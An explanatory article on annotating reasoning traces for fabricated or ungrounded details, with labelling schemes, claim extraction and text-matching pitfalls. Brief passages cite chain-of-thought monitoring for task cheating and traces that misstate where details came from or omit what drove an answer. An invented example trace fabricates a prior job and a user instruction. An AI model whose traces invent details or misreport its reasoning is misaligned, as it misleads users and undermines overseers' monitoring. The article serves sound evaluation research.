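# Hallucinated details in AI reasoning traces: measuring whether recalled context is grounded in evidence

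## What it means for a detail in a reasoning trace to be grounded

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text before it. Many current models write out some working before they answer, and this working is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. The *supplied context* is everything the model receives to read, including the instructions, the question, any documents, earlier turns of the conversation and the results of tools such as a web search. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, represent this process as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and returns a trace T and an answer A. Supplied context covers both x and C.

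A detail in a reasoning trace is grounded when an identifiable source supports it, either a passage in the supplied context or an outside reference. A trace about a contract may include the date on page two, a rule of contract law and a claim that the user is in a hurry. The model may have copied the date accurately, learned the rule in training and invented the claim about the user, and the wording would not show the difference. Checking whether a detail is grounded therefore requires comparing it with a source.

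### Why people read traces

Developers first had models write out their reasoning to get better answers. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised scores on reasoning tasks, and developers later trained models to write long traces without that instruction. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives performance as the main reason models write out their reasoning. Letting other people read the reasoning is a second, incidental use.

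The second use has become important. Readers can check an answer by following its steps, and programmers can look for where a failed run went wrong. Developers also use monitors, usually other language models, to check traces for bad conduct such as cheating on a task. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) call this monitoring one of the most valuable tools for overseeing advanced systems, and report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all disclosed signs that it is getting harder.

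Each of these uses treats the details in a trace as largely accurate, but the way developers train models gives only limited reason to do so. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that prominent published training recipes reward the outcome. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, scored the correctness of the answer and the format of the output, but not the content of the trace. Under such a scheme, an invented detail carries no penalty unless it harms the answer. Methods for scoring individual steps exist, but these recipes don't use them.

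### Where a detail can come from

A detail can come from the supplied context, from the model's training, or from the model's own earlier sentences. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) similarly divides the influences on each token into the prompt, the words just before it, and the output so far. These influences can act together, so it is hard to attribute a detail to exactly one of them.

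The facts a model learns in training affect how it handles a document. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions, wrote twelve questions on each, and then replaced the familiar people, companies and dates with fictitious ones while keeping the required reasoning the same. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models they tested did worse on the fictitious versions, with a drop of up to 15.7% for the worst pairing of model and question type. If the models had worked from the document alone, the swap should have made little difference. They rarely gave the real-world answer from memory, so memory seems to help them read the document in some less direct way. A detail in a reasoning trace may therefore depend on both the document and training.

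The model's own sentences matter because each one becomes part of the context for the next. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) examined hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported content, step by step. In nearly 70% of cases, the model otherwise knew the fact but got it wrong under the influence of its preceding reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that traces containing a wrong fact end in the right answer less often, although the study observed the wrong facts and did not plant them. A date invented in the second sentence of a trace may return in the ninth as an established premise, which makes the ninth sentence hard to label because it accurately repeats an invented detail.

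In commercial products, an ungrounded detail could also come from a model that summarises the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, the reasoning text that customers see is always a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models also expose only summaries. A study of invented details in the trace itself therefore needs the full trace.

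A reader can't tell from the text of a trace alone which of these origins a detail has. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for documents that overlap with a model's training data, where text the model read and text it recalled can be identical. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gives a very simple example. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether its document states that fact or is about something else.

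One way to find out where an answer came from is to ask the model. Afendulev and colleagues did this with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and traced the reply to internal state left over from answering the question. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory and the experimenters then added a document containing the fact, the reply never changed to name the document as the source. So the reply depends on something about how the answer arose. It is still unclear whether such replies are accurate in general, and the tests used short factual questions with the models' reasoning mode off or absent.

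Traces can also misreport where a detail came from. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined responses in which models had adopted a planted false detail. In one, the planted detail put The Hague in Douglas County, and the trace from Llama 4 Maverick reads "I found that there is indeed a The Hague, a village in Nebraska". The village is invented, and the trace presents a detail from the supplied context as a separate finding. The study flagged such claims in 15.2% of the 363 Llama responses that had adopted a planted detail, or about 9% after correction. Llama was a clear outlier, so the figure does not represent models in general.

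Readers can't easily notice any of this. A trace often looks like a logical derivation, and *State over Tokens* (2025) notes that it can convince people while leaving out factors that shaped the answer. Wang and colleagues also point out that invented content looks more credible when the text around it is structured and coherent.

### Three questions about the same detail

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, separates three questions that discussions of "hallucinated reasoning" tend to conflate: whether a detail is true (factuality), whether the supplied context supports it (source faithfulness), and whether it helped produce the answer (process faithfulness). Source faithfulness is also called *context faithfulness*, which is more exact when the source is the material the model was given to read.

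Context faithfulness means that the supplied context supports each step of a trace. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, counts a step as context-faithful only if every claim it introduces is directly supported by the documents or follows from them by valid deduction. Without the allowance for deduction, any step that did some reasoning would fail. A step fails if it contradicts the documents or adds information they don't contain.

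A detail is grounded if the documents support it, whether or not it is true. A correct statement from outside the documents is therefore ungrounded, while a false statement can be grounded. In experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, some documents consisted of the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo", and the researchers instructed the model to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge. The context-faithful answer was then "Tokyo", even though it is false.

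How much it matters that a source doesn't mention a detail depends on the task. The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* counts missing support as a failure when an answer must rest on a particular document, but treats a claim as undecided when an open search for facts finds no source for it. An annotator who ignores this distinction will mark a good deal of correct general knowledge as invented.

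*Process faithfulness* is whether a trace reflects what produced the model's answer. A trace can fall short by giving a reason that had no effect or by omitting one that did, and reading it alone will not reveal either fault. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains why with a chain of three parts: a problem, an intermediate step and a solution. Even if all three are consistent with one another, the model may have used the intermediate step to reach the solution, or it may have gone straight from the problem to the solution and written the step as an explanation after the fact. The text is the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to change the intermediate step and see whether the solution changes. An annotator with a trace and a good source can often judge truth and support, but judging process faithfulness requires an intervention on the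 model.

Process faithfulness is also distinct from usefulness to a monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that each needs its own evidence, because faithfulness concerns what drives the model's behaviour, while monitorability concerns whether an outside reader can detect errors or misconduct.

A case from Pham and colleagues shows that the three questions can have different answers. The prompt asked for the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters, and expressly forbade using information from outside the passages provided. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote that the club IF Brommapojkarna "is actually based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm", then correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The statement about Bromma is true, but it appears nowhere in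 the passages, so the step is context-unfaithful. Pham and colleagues treat the statement as a shortcut to the answer through memorised geography, which is plausible. But one of the passages calls another club a "Stockholm rival" of Brommapojkarna, and the model could have got Stockholm from that phrase alone. We can't tell from the written trace which explanation is right.

The correctness of the final answer is a poor measure of whether the details in a trace are grounded. In the human-annotated test set of GRACE, 49.5% of the traces with at least one context-unfaithful step still ended in the right answer. The set's 437 traces were chosen because automatic judges disagreed about them, so this share describes hard cases and may not carry over to ordinary ones. Puduppully and colleagues found a similar result in a setting where a program could check every step. They trained small models,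 about the size of GPT-2, on synthetic school mathematics. Invalid traces became more common as problems grew harder than any in training, and at the hardest level tested, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. In more than half of those invalid traces, the form and arithmetic were correct and the only errors were in which quantities a step used. Models of that size are a weak guide to the rate in current systems, but the result shows that a right answer does not guarantee valid steps. On the process side, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between its overall measures of unfaithfulness and the correctness of answers.

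### An invented example: the Orchard Clinic

Real traces are long, and their sources longer. The following example is invented, and short enough to check by eye. A user gives a model this memo:

> Orchard Clinic opened in 1998. Lena Ortiz has directed it since 2011. It has 14 beds.

The user then asks whether Ortiz was director when the clinic turned 15. The memo and the question are the whole of the supplied context. The model produces this trace, to which the numbers are an addition:

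> (1) The memo says the clinic opened in 1998. (2) So it turned 15 in 2013. (3) Ortiz took over in 2011 after serving as deputy director. (4) I recall that clinics need a medical director. (5) The user asked for a one-word answer. (6) Maybe it opened in 1989; no, 1998. (7) Yes.

The answer is right. The clinic turned 15 in 2013, and Ortiz had been director for about two years. Yet two of the sentences contain invented details. The memo has nothing about a period as deputy director, and the user never asked for a one-word answer. Calling these details invented describes how the text relates to its source. It doesn't imply an intent to deceive, which would need separate evidence, as Yu and colleagues stress in their survey.

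Suppose a staff record confirmed that Ortiz had been deputy director. The detail in (3) would then be true but still unsupported by the memo. The argument doesn't need this detail, since only the years 1998 and 2011 matter, but the model's output could still have depended on it. Sentence (5) seems more likely to have affected the output. The final answer is a single word, so the imaginary instruction may have shaped the form of the reply without changing its content.

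Other sentences are harder to classify. The memo doesn't have enough information to confirm or refute the general statement about clinics in (4), and (6) states a wrong year and then withdraws it. Even (3) combines the invented detail with the year 2011, which comes from the memo, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would be wrong about one of them.

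## Define the labels and split the trace into claims

A *claim* is the smallest statement in a trace that someone can check on its own. One sentence can contain several claims, as sentence (3) of the Orchard Clinic trace does, so an annotator has to know where each claim begins and ends as well as what the labels mean. The labels come first because they determine how finely to split the text.

### Six labels, in order

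The annotator takes one claim at a time, goes down this list and stops at the first label that fits.

1. *No factual claim.* The passage asserts nothing about the prompt, a document, the user or the world. Plans ("let me check the dates"), expressions of doubt and open guesses belong here.
2. *Copied.* The claim repeats the supplied context word for word, or nearly so.
3. *Grounded recall.* An identifiable source directly supports the claim. The source may be a supplied document or an outside reference.
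4. *Valid inference.* The trace draws the claim as a conclusion, and it follows from premises that themselves have support.
5. *Fabricated.* The trace states the detail as given or remembered, but its source contradicts it, or the annotator has read the whole source and the detail isn't there.
6. *Unverifiable.* The annotator has no source that could settle the claim.

A conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises fits none of the six labels. For example, "So it turned 15 in 2014" would be an arithmetic error, with no detail presented as a remembered fact. Such mistakes should be counted separately as reasoning errors so that the fabrication rate doesn't partly measure the model's arithmetic ability.

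Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, tested similar rules. They cut traces into short passages and labeled each with one of eight types, based on its role in the argument: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection or conclusion. A restatement copies or paraphrases the prompt or an earlier passage and adds nothing new. A fact comes from the model's own knowledge and is not already in the prompt or earlier in the trace. A passage that uses values or content from earlier passages to reach something new is reasoning, however trivial the step. A reflection, such as "This is confusing", is a passage that an editor could delete without leaving a gap in the argument.

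An annotator can use these types to choose what to check a passage against: the prompt for a restatement, an outside reference for a fact, and the premises for a piece of reasoning. The types don't indicate whether a passage is true, so "Hydrochloric acid is a weak acid" would count as a fact even though it is false.

People can apply the types consistently. Four of the authors labelled 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry, with two working separately on each trace. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.885 for the types and 0.919 for the links between passages. When two annotators chose different types, one had usually chosen reasoning. For instance, one labelled a sentence about using the midpoint formula as reasoning and the other labelled it as planning. They all used a segmentation prepared by one author, so these figures don't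 show whether people would divide a trace in the same places. The figures also measure agreement only on a passage's function, and agreement on whether it is grounded could well be lower.

### The Orchard Clinic trace, labelled

Cutting the seven sentences wherever two parts could get different labels produces nine parts.

| Part | Content, made self-contained | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
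| 1 | The memo gives 1998 as the year Orchard Clinic opened | Copied | First sentence of the memo |
| 2 | Orchard Clinic turned 15 in 2013 | Valid inference | 1998 + 15 = 2013 |
| 3a | Lena Ortiz took over as director of Orchard Clinic in 2011 | Grounded recall | The memo has this in other words |
| 3b | Ortiz had been a deputy director before that | Fabricated | Absent from the memo |
| 4 | Clinics need a medical director | Unverifiable | The memo doesn't cover it, and the annotator has no other source |
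| 5 | The user asked for a one-word answer | Fabricated | The prompt contains no such request |
| 6a | Perhaps Orchard Clinic opened in 1989 | No factual claim | An open guess |
| 6b | Orchard Clinic opened in 1998 | Copied | First sentence of the memo |
| 7 | Ortiz was director when the clinic turned 15 | Valid inference | Ortiz has been director since 2011, and the clinic turned 15 in 2013 |

Eight of the nine parts are factual claims, and two of the eight are fabricated.

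The label for 3b depends on the memo being the only source on Ortiz. If the memo had been about a well-known politician, an earlier job might have come from the model's training data, and the annotator would need to check a reference before labeling it invented.

### Hard cases and what they do to the count

Published schemes differ in how they label a true fact that the documents don't contain. Pham and colleagues count it as an error. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of eleven kinds of hallucination, counts unsupported information as an error only where the task requires strict adherence to the given context. A checker that searches the web would mark the fact as correct.

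With the six labels, the fact is grounded recall, and the annotator notes that its source is outside the supplied context, so a study can calculate context faithfulness separately from the same annotations. Suppose a licensing handbook confirmed that clinics need a medical director. Sentence (4) would become grounded recall, but it would still be an error under a scheme that accepts only the supplied documents, so the trace would have three errors under that scheme instead of two. An outside source can't make a false attribution true, however. If the trace had read "the memo says Ortiz was deputy director", a staff record would confirm the job, but the claim about the memo would still be false.

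Labeling schemes also differ on how to treat claims that no available source can settle. Xu and colleagues classify information as fabrication if reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove it. A separate label is safer, because an annotator's failure to find a source is weak evidence that the model invented something. This choice can change a score considerably. When Xu and colleagues tested another detector, ANAH-v2, they had to convert its labels to yes-or-no verdicts, and they scored both "Unverifiable Hallucination" and "No Fact" as 0.5. On the Orchard Clinic trace, that convention would add half an error for sentence (4) and another half for the guess about 1989.

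Whether a paraphrase is labeled as copied or recalled doesn't affect the number of fabrications, but it can affect the rate. "Ortiz took over in 2011" and "Lena Ortiz has directed it since 2011" share few words, so 3a is grounded recall. Under a broader definition of copying, 3a would be copied, and the two fabrications would be two of five claims that the model did not copy, instead of two of six. A paraphrase that adds something needs to be split, which is why 3a and 3b are separate claims.

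An open guess such as "Maybe it opened in 1989" makes no factual claim. Counting it as one would give three errors in nine claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every statement as verifiable includes examples and hypotheticals, and can penalise a model unfairly. Reasoning traces contain many of both, including assumptions the model makes to refute them. But a hedging word alone doesn't make a statement a guess. Lee and colleagues caution their annotators that models often put "I think that" in front of an ordinary fact. A workable test is whether the trace leaves the matter open. A later sentence that treats 1989 as established is fabricated.

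If sentence (6) had instead read "It opened in 1989. No, 1998," the model would have stated a false year and withdrawn it at once. The first statement is fabricated under the definition, and the annotator should also mark it *withdrawn* so that a study can report the count with and without such cases. The annotator should still check the withdrawn statement against its source, because a retraction is poor evidence that the original statement was false. In the traces that Lee and colleagues examined, 64% of the steps that a model later corrected had been right, and 84% of the corrections were right.

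Withdrawn statements should be treated separately because self-correction is common in good reasoning. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, scored how sharply each line reverses earlier work in 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition mathematics. At a fairly low threshold, more than 90% of the traces with correct answers contained a reversal. On the 2024 problems, the first reversal typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in incorrect ones. Many reversals involve no false statement, so they aren't a count of withdrawn fabrications, but they suggest that counting every withdrawn slip would sharply raise the rate of fabrications per trace. Withdrawn statements should still be recorded, because reversals that cluster late in a trace were associated with wrong answers.

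Together, these choices can change the error rate considerably. Under the strictest options, the Orchard Clinic trace has four errors in nine parts: the deputy post, the medical director, the one-word answer and the year 1989. Under the most lenient options, and with a staff record that confirms the deputy post, it has one error in eight parts.

Errors can also pass from one sentence to another. If the trace continued, "So Ortiz had held two senior posts by 2013," the new sentence would follow from sentence (3), but one of its premises would be invented. Lee and colleagues separate *direct errors*, which are wrong although everything they rest on is right, from *propagated errors*, which follow correctly from an earlier mistake. Similarly, the new sentence gets the label fabricated and the mark *inherited*, as does any sentence that merely repeats the deputy post. An earlier sentence of the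 trace can never serve as the source for a later one. Without the mark, ten repetitions of the deputy post would raise the count from two fabrications to twelve, although they add no new invented details.

### Sentence, reasoning step or atomic claim

Many studies label *reasoning steps*, but *TRACES* (2026) concludes that the literature has no agreed definition of the term. It lists several ways of finding steps, such as cutting at sentences or paragraphs, having the model write special markers between thoughts, and asking another model to divide the text. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most work starts a new step at every blank line, which can split a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases. *Reasoning Jury* instead splits only at blank lines that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

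Formatting affects the number of units. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi treat every non-empty line as a segment, so the same reasoning written with fewer line breaks would have fewer segments. Their median trace has 330 segments on one set of problems and 405 on the other.

Steps work well for studying an argument's structure, but one step can contain several details. Sentences are smaller and easy to find, and an annotator can point to them in the original text. But no single label fits a sentence that is only half grounded, such as (3).

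Lee and colleagues normally keep a sentence whole, but split it when its clauses do different jobs, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." They also compared how people and language models split sentences. In nearly all the mismatches, one side split a sentence that the other left whole, and the models split more finely in 64% of these cases. These differences usually didn't change the overall structure of the argument. They affect a fabrication rate more, because each extra piece increases its denominator.

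An *atomic claim* conveys a single piece of information. Splitting sentences into atomic claims solves the problem of sentence (3), but it can remove context needed to check a claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If this is shortened to "France has a population of 64.5 million", nobody can properly check it without the year and the area. If the sentence is kept whole, a wrong year makes the entire claim wrong, even when everything else is right.

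TriQua keeps the core statement and attaches the year and the exclusion to it as qualifiers. A checker sees them together but scores them separately. Suppose only the year is wrong, and the text also correctly states that France is in Europe. Counting each full statement as one unit gives an error rate of one in two, while TriQua's units give one in four.

The choice of method matters just as much on real text, so a rate per claim means little unless the study names its extractor. Liu and colleagues ran three extraction systems on the same 200 long answers from GPT-4. RefChecker, which reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, produced 5,198 claims. VeriScore, which writes claims as full sentences, produced 10,686. TriQua produced 15,216 units before removing repeats, counting each qualifier separately.

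Smaller units don't always make checking more accurate, either. Liu and colleagues also tested short claims that came with their evidence. The largest checking model they report on did best when it judged each claim whole, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, here out of 100) of 86.2. Splitting the claims lowered the score to 85.9 with TriQua, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker. Splitting can introduce mistakes, and the whole claim fails if any part is rejected.

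It makes sense to split a sentence only where its parts could get different labels, so sentences (1), (2) and (5) can stay whole. Keeping each claim's sentence number lets a study report results per sentence as well as per claim.

### Extracting claims and making them self-contained

A claim taken out of its sentence often stops making sense. *WildClaims* (2025) gives the example "It was released in 2010", which a checker can't verify without knowing that "it" means the first iPad. Replacing words like "it" with what they refer to is called *decontextualisation*. For example, "So it turned 15 in 2013" becomes "Orchard Clinic turned 15 in 2013".

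*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs a model to follow a typical procedure. The model first decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable. It then rewrites the sentence to stand alone, identifies how its parts relate, and splits it into claims. It can stop early with the result "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized". The second result is useful because it gives the model an alternative to guessing what an ambiguous pronoun means.

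*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) distinguishes decomposition, which divides a sentence, from decontextualisation, which adds information. Decontextualisation therefore carries a different risk, because the added information can be wrong. For example, sentence (3) has Ortiz "serving as deputy director" without naming the employer. If an extractor writes "Ortiz was deputy director of Orchard Clinic", it has added the employer itself, and a checker would then attribute that detail to the model.

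Extraction can also lose qualifying words or whole claims. If it drops "maybe" from sentence (6), an acknowledged guess becomes a false claim. A system designed to collect facts about the world could miss "The user asked for a one-word answer", which is one of the two fabrications in the trace.

Liu and colleagues measured how often extraction goes wrong by having two LLM judges (language models prompted to label another model's output) decide whether the original text supported each extracted claim. On simple biographies, the judges accepted more than 99% of the claims from all three systems. On the long GPT-4 answers, which include more abstract material, they rejected 1% to 2% of TriQua's claims, 3% to 4% of VeriScore's and 7% to 9% of RefChecker's. VeriScore did best at making claims self-contained, but manual inspection showed that it sometimes did so by adding information that wasn't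 in the text. Because the percentages come from automatic judges, they are better for comparing systems than as exact error rates. Still, if a model seldom fabricates, extraction errors of this size could account for much of the apparent fabrication.

One safeguard is to check the list of claims against the trace for both omissions and additions. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for traces about logic puzzles. A rule-based program finds an initial set of claims, a model adds any that are missing, and a further pass removes every claim that no sentence in the trace contains. Under the instructions, a claim repeated in different sentences stays in the list each time, which preserves the record of how an invented detail spreads.

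Another option is to keep each sentence as written and give the checker the source document and all the preceding sentences, as Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *ContextCheck*. They call a sentence *context-dependent* if a reader with only the document would need something from earlier in the response to fully understand it. In their example, a response introduces two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, recommends "the former" for photography, and continues, "Its body is made of titanium." The checker traces "its" to "the former" and then to the Stellar Pro, and finds the titanium body in the product specifications. It labels each sentence as attributable to the document, not attributable, or contradicted.

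Yin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this. On context-dependent sentences from summaries of council meetings, it scored 92.2 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the supported and unsupported classes. The best comparable checker scored 79.7. The model's score fell to 88.6 when the researchers removed the preceding sentences from both training and testing. The score was 93.5 when GPT-5 first rewrote each sentence to stand alone, so reading sentences in context scored only slightly lower and avoided a second model call for each one.

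Four language models labeled the test sentences, and the majority verdict of three human annotators matched those labels in 118 of 120 sampled cases. However, Yin and colleagues had kept only the sentences on which all four models agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The sentences also came from summaries, where self-correction and abandoned ideas are rarer than in reasoning traces.

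Anyone applying the method to a trace can use earlier sentences to work out what "it" or "that year" refers to, but not as evidence that a statement is grounded, because those sentences may themselves be invented.

### Why distilling a trace hides fabrications

Long traces take a lot of work to check. RACE, a detector presented in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), first reduces them to their essential steps. An extraction model receives the question, the answer and the full trace, and outputs the smallest set of steps sufficient to reach the answer. To create training data for this model, the researchers had a larger model summarise each trace in several ways. They kept the summaries that led to the correct answer, chose the most concise, and discarded any whose meaning departed too far from the original trace.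 In one test, the extracted steps averaged between 85 and 100 tokens.

RACE then looks for signs that the final answer is wrong. It compares the distilled steps across several attempts at the same question, measures how much the answers vary, and tests how well the steps predict the answers. Distillation helps here. On questions that require combining several facts, RACE scored 81.0 with the model QwQ-32B, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while a simpler combination that compared undistilled traces scored 78.2.

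Counting fabricated details is a different task, and distillation removes some of the details to be counted. The essential steps of the Orchard Clinic trace are that the clinic opened in 1998 and turned 15 in 2013, and that Ortiz has been director since 2011. The trace's two fabrications are the deputy post and the one-word instruction. The answer doesn't depend on either, so a good distillation omits both and leaves no fabrications to count.

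This probably happens often. In the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Many were in lines of thought that the model had abandoned. An LLM judge identified these errors, which were errors of logic in mathematics and science, and a manual check fully confirmed only 61% of a sample. The figure therefore doesn't apply directly to invented details. But if fabrications are distributed similarly, a method that keeps only the path to the answer would miss most of them.

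RACE partly tracks what it discards. One part of its score is the share of named entities, such as people, places and dates, that appear in the full trace but not in the distilled steps. This measures how much material was removed, but not whether any of it was false. A job title such as "deputy director" would probably not count as an entity. The measure is also a weak sign of wrong answers, scoring between 51 and 57 across five models when used alone.

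To count fabrications, researchers need to segment the whole trace. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) instructs a model to preserve repetition, hesitation and side explorations, and not to merge similar steps or tidy the reasoning. However, the model can still describe each step in its own words, which could change a detail. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) sets a stricter rule that the segments, joined in order, must reproduce the original trace exactly. A simple program can check this before labelling begins. Lee and colleagues found that models often break such a rule when they divide a long trace in one pass. The researchers therefore used fixed rules to split the text into paragraphs, had a model divide those further, and then used a program to align the pieces with the original.

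## Find what was copied from the prompt, and whether it was copied correctly

*Copied* is the easiest label to assign, because a program can do most of the checking. It removes formatting differences between the claim and the supplied context, then looks for exact shared sequences of words. If it finds none, it aligns the claim with the most similar passage to look for a near match. Claims that still have no match go to an LLM judge, since a faithful paraphrase may share almost no words with its source.

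### Normalising and exact matching

An exact comparison can fail over trivial differences, such as a line break in the middle of a sentence or curly quotation marks in the document where the trace has straight ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Their checker first looks for an exact match. If it finds none, it converts both texts to lower case and a standard character encoding, replaces curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones, collapses runs of spaces, and strips bullets, table markup and reference marks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% of quotations matched exactly and another 23.9% matched only after this normalisation. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 99.5% and 0.5%.

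A failed exact match is weak evidence that a model invented an excerpt. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) checked excerpts that six models cited in answers to veterinary questions. The share of exact matches ranged from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4, but the lower figure alone doesn't show that Mistral's model made up more than half of its excerpts.

Normalising too much can make different numbers look the same. A program that deletes all punctuation turns 1.5 into 15 and −285 into 285, so decimal points and minus signs have to stay.

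Exact matching also needs a minimum length, because short phrases can match by chance. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026), which measures how much of a song or book appears word for word in a huge text collection, ignores shared sequences of fewer than five words. That minimum is too strict for a three-sentence memo, where chance matches are much less likely. It would miss "clinic opened in 1998", a four-word phrase that the Orchard Clinic trace plainly copied from its memo.

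### Measuring overlap

*Newsroom* (2018), a dataset of news summaries, introduced two measures of how much one text copies from another. A program goes through the summary and, wherever a word also appears in the article, marks the longest shared sequence that starts there. If |f| is the number of words in a marked fragment f, and |S| is the number of words in the whole summary, then:

coverage = (sum of |f| over all fragments) / |S|

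density = (sum of |f|² over all fragments) / |S|

Coverage is the share of words that lie inside some copied fragment. Density gives extra weight to long fragments, because it squares their length.

Sentence (1) of the Orchard Clinic trace, "The memo says the clinic opened in 1998", has eight words. It shares one four-word fragment with the memo, so its coverage is 4/8 = 0.5 and its density is 16/8 = 2. Claim 3a, "Ortiz took over in 2011", paraphrases the memo. It shares three separate words with it ("Ortiz", "in" and "2011"), so its coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and its density is 3/5 = 0.6. Density correctly ranks sentence (1) as more copied than the paraphrase, while coverage ranks them the other way round.

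Neither measure detects a copying mistake. If sentence (1) gave the year incorrectly as 1989, its density would fall to 9/8, or about 1.1, which is still well above that of the correct paraphrase.

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formulas to six models' answers to 839 questions about supplied passages. Models that copied more made fewer statements unsupported by the passages. This may be partly arithmetic, since copying more of an answer correctly leaves less of it that could be invented.

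### Why no similarity threshold is safe

Near matching usually relies on *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. A common way to get a similarity score is to divide the distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. The program accepts matches that score above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a trace contains the false statement "Orchard Clinic opened in 1988". It differs from the memo in one of 29 characters, so its similarity is 97% and it passes even a strict threshold of 95%. The memo's sentence about Ortiz is 14 characters longer than the correct paraphrase "Ortiz took over in 2011", so turning one into the other takes at least 14 edits and the similarity can't exceed 62%. A threshold of 70% therefore accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. No threshold can do the reverse,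 because the false statement scores higher.

Counting edits in words instead of characters has a similar weakness. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) accepts a match if the edits are no more than 15% of the text's length and no more than ten tokens. If each word counts as a token, a seven-word sentence can have one changed word, so "Lena Ortiz has directed it since 2017" passes.

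What a checker compares also matters. A quotation checker in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) compares each quotation with an entire passage and labels any similarity of 0.8 or more "exact". It would label a copy of the whole Orchard Clinic memo "exact" even with one wrong digit, because the similarity would be 0.99. A perfect quotation of only the memo's first sentence would score about 0.52 and be labeled "partial", because the rest of the memo counts as a mismatch.

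These errors are common enough to change results. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a manual check of 115 citations whose titles a program had matched against real publications. At a threshold of 80%, the program accepted 24 invented citations and rejected one genuine one. At 90%, it accepted eight invented citations and rejected three genuine ones. At 95%, it accepted even fewer invented citations but rejected more genuine ones, for instance because a subtitle differed, and overall accuracy stayed the same.

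The choice of threshold can also matter less than the kind of text being checked. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) counts a passage that Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted from a paper as hallucinated if it falls below a similarity threshold. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 70% cut the hallucination rate from 7.74% to 6.14%. Keeping the threshold at 80% but leaving out passages that explained tables and figures cut the rate to 1.44%. Most of the apparent hallucinations were therefore in these explanations, which a model has to put into its own words, so text matching is a poor test of them.

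It is safer to use the similarity score only to find the right passage, and then to check which words differ. A claim that only drops a "the" is still *copied*, but it is a fabricated detail if a number, date, name or unit has changed, or a "not" has been added or removed, even when the rest of the wording is the same.

An LLM judge can look for copying errors in a trace. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) used o4-mini to find probabilities that a model had miscopied from the problem statement. The first author checked 30 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 25. If copying errors are rare, the judge's own mistakes could be as numerous as the errors it was meant to count.

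### Count copies separately

Reasoning models often start by repeating the question. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found such an echo in 71% to 86% of the traces that three open models wrote on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their detector is a small neural network that compares the question with the first 32 words of the trace. They trained it on labels from GPT-4.1, and it was right on 91% of held-out traces. It looks for repeated meaning, so it also catches reworded questions.

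Models also return to the question later in a trace. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) print a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 works out how many bolts of fibre a robe takes. The model quotes the two-sentence problem in full at the start, then quotes or restates parts of it at least four more times before answering. They also found that the share of repeated five-word sequences in a trace rose with the difficulty of the mathematics problem.

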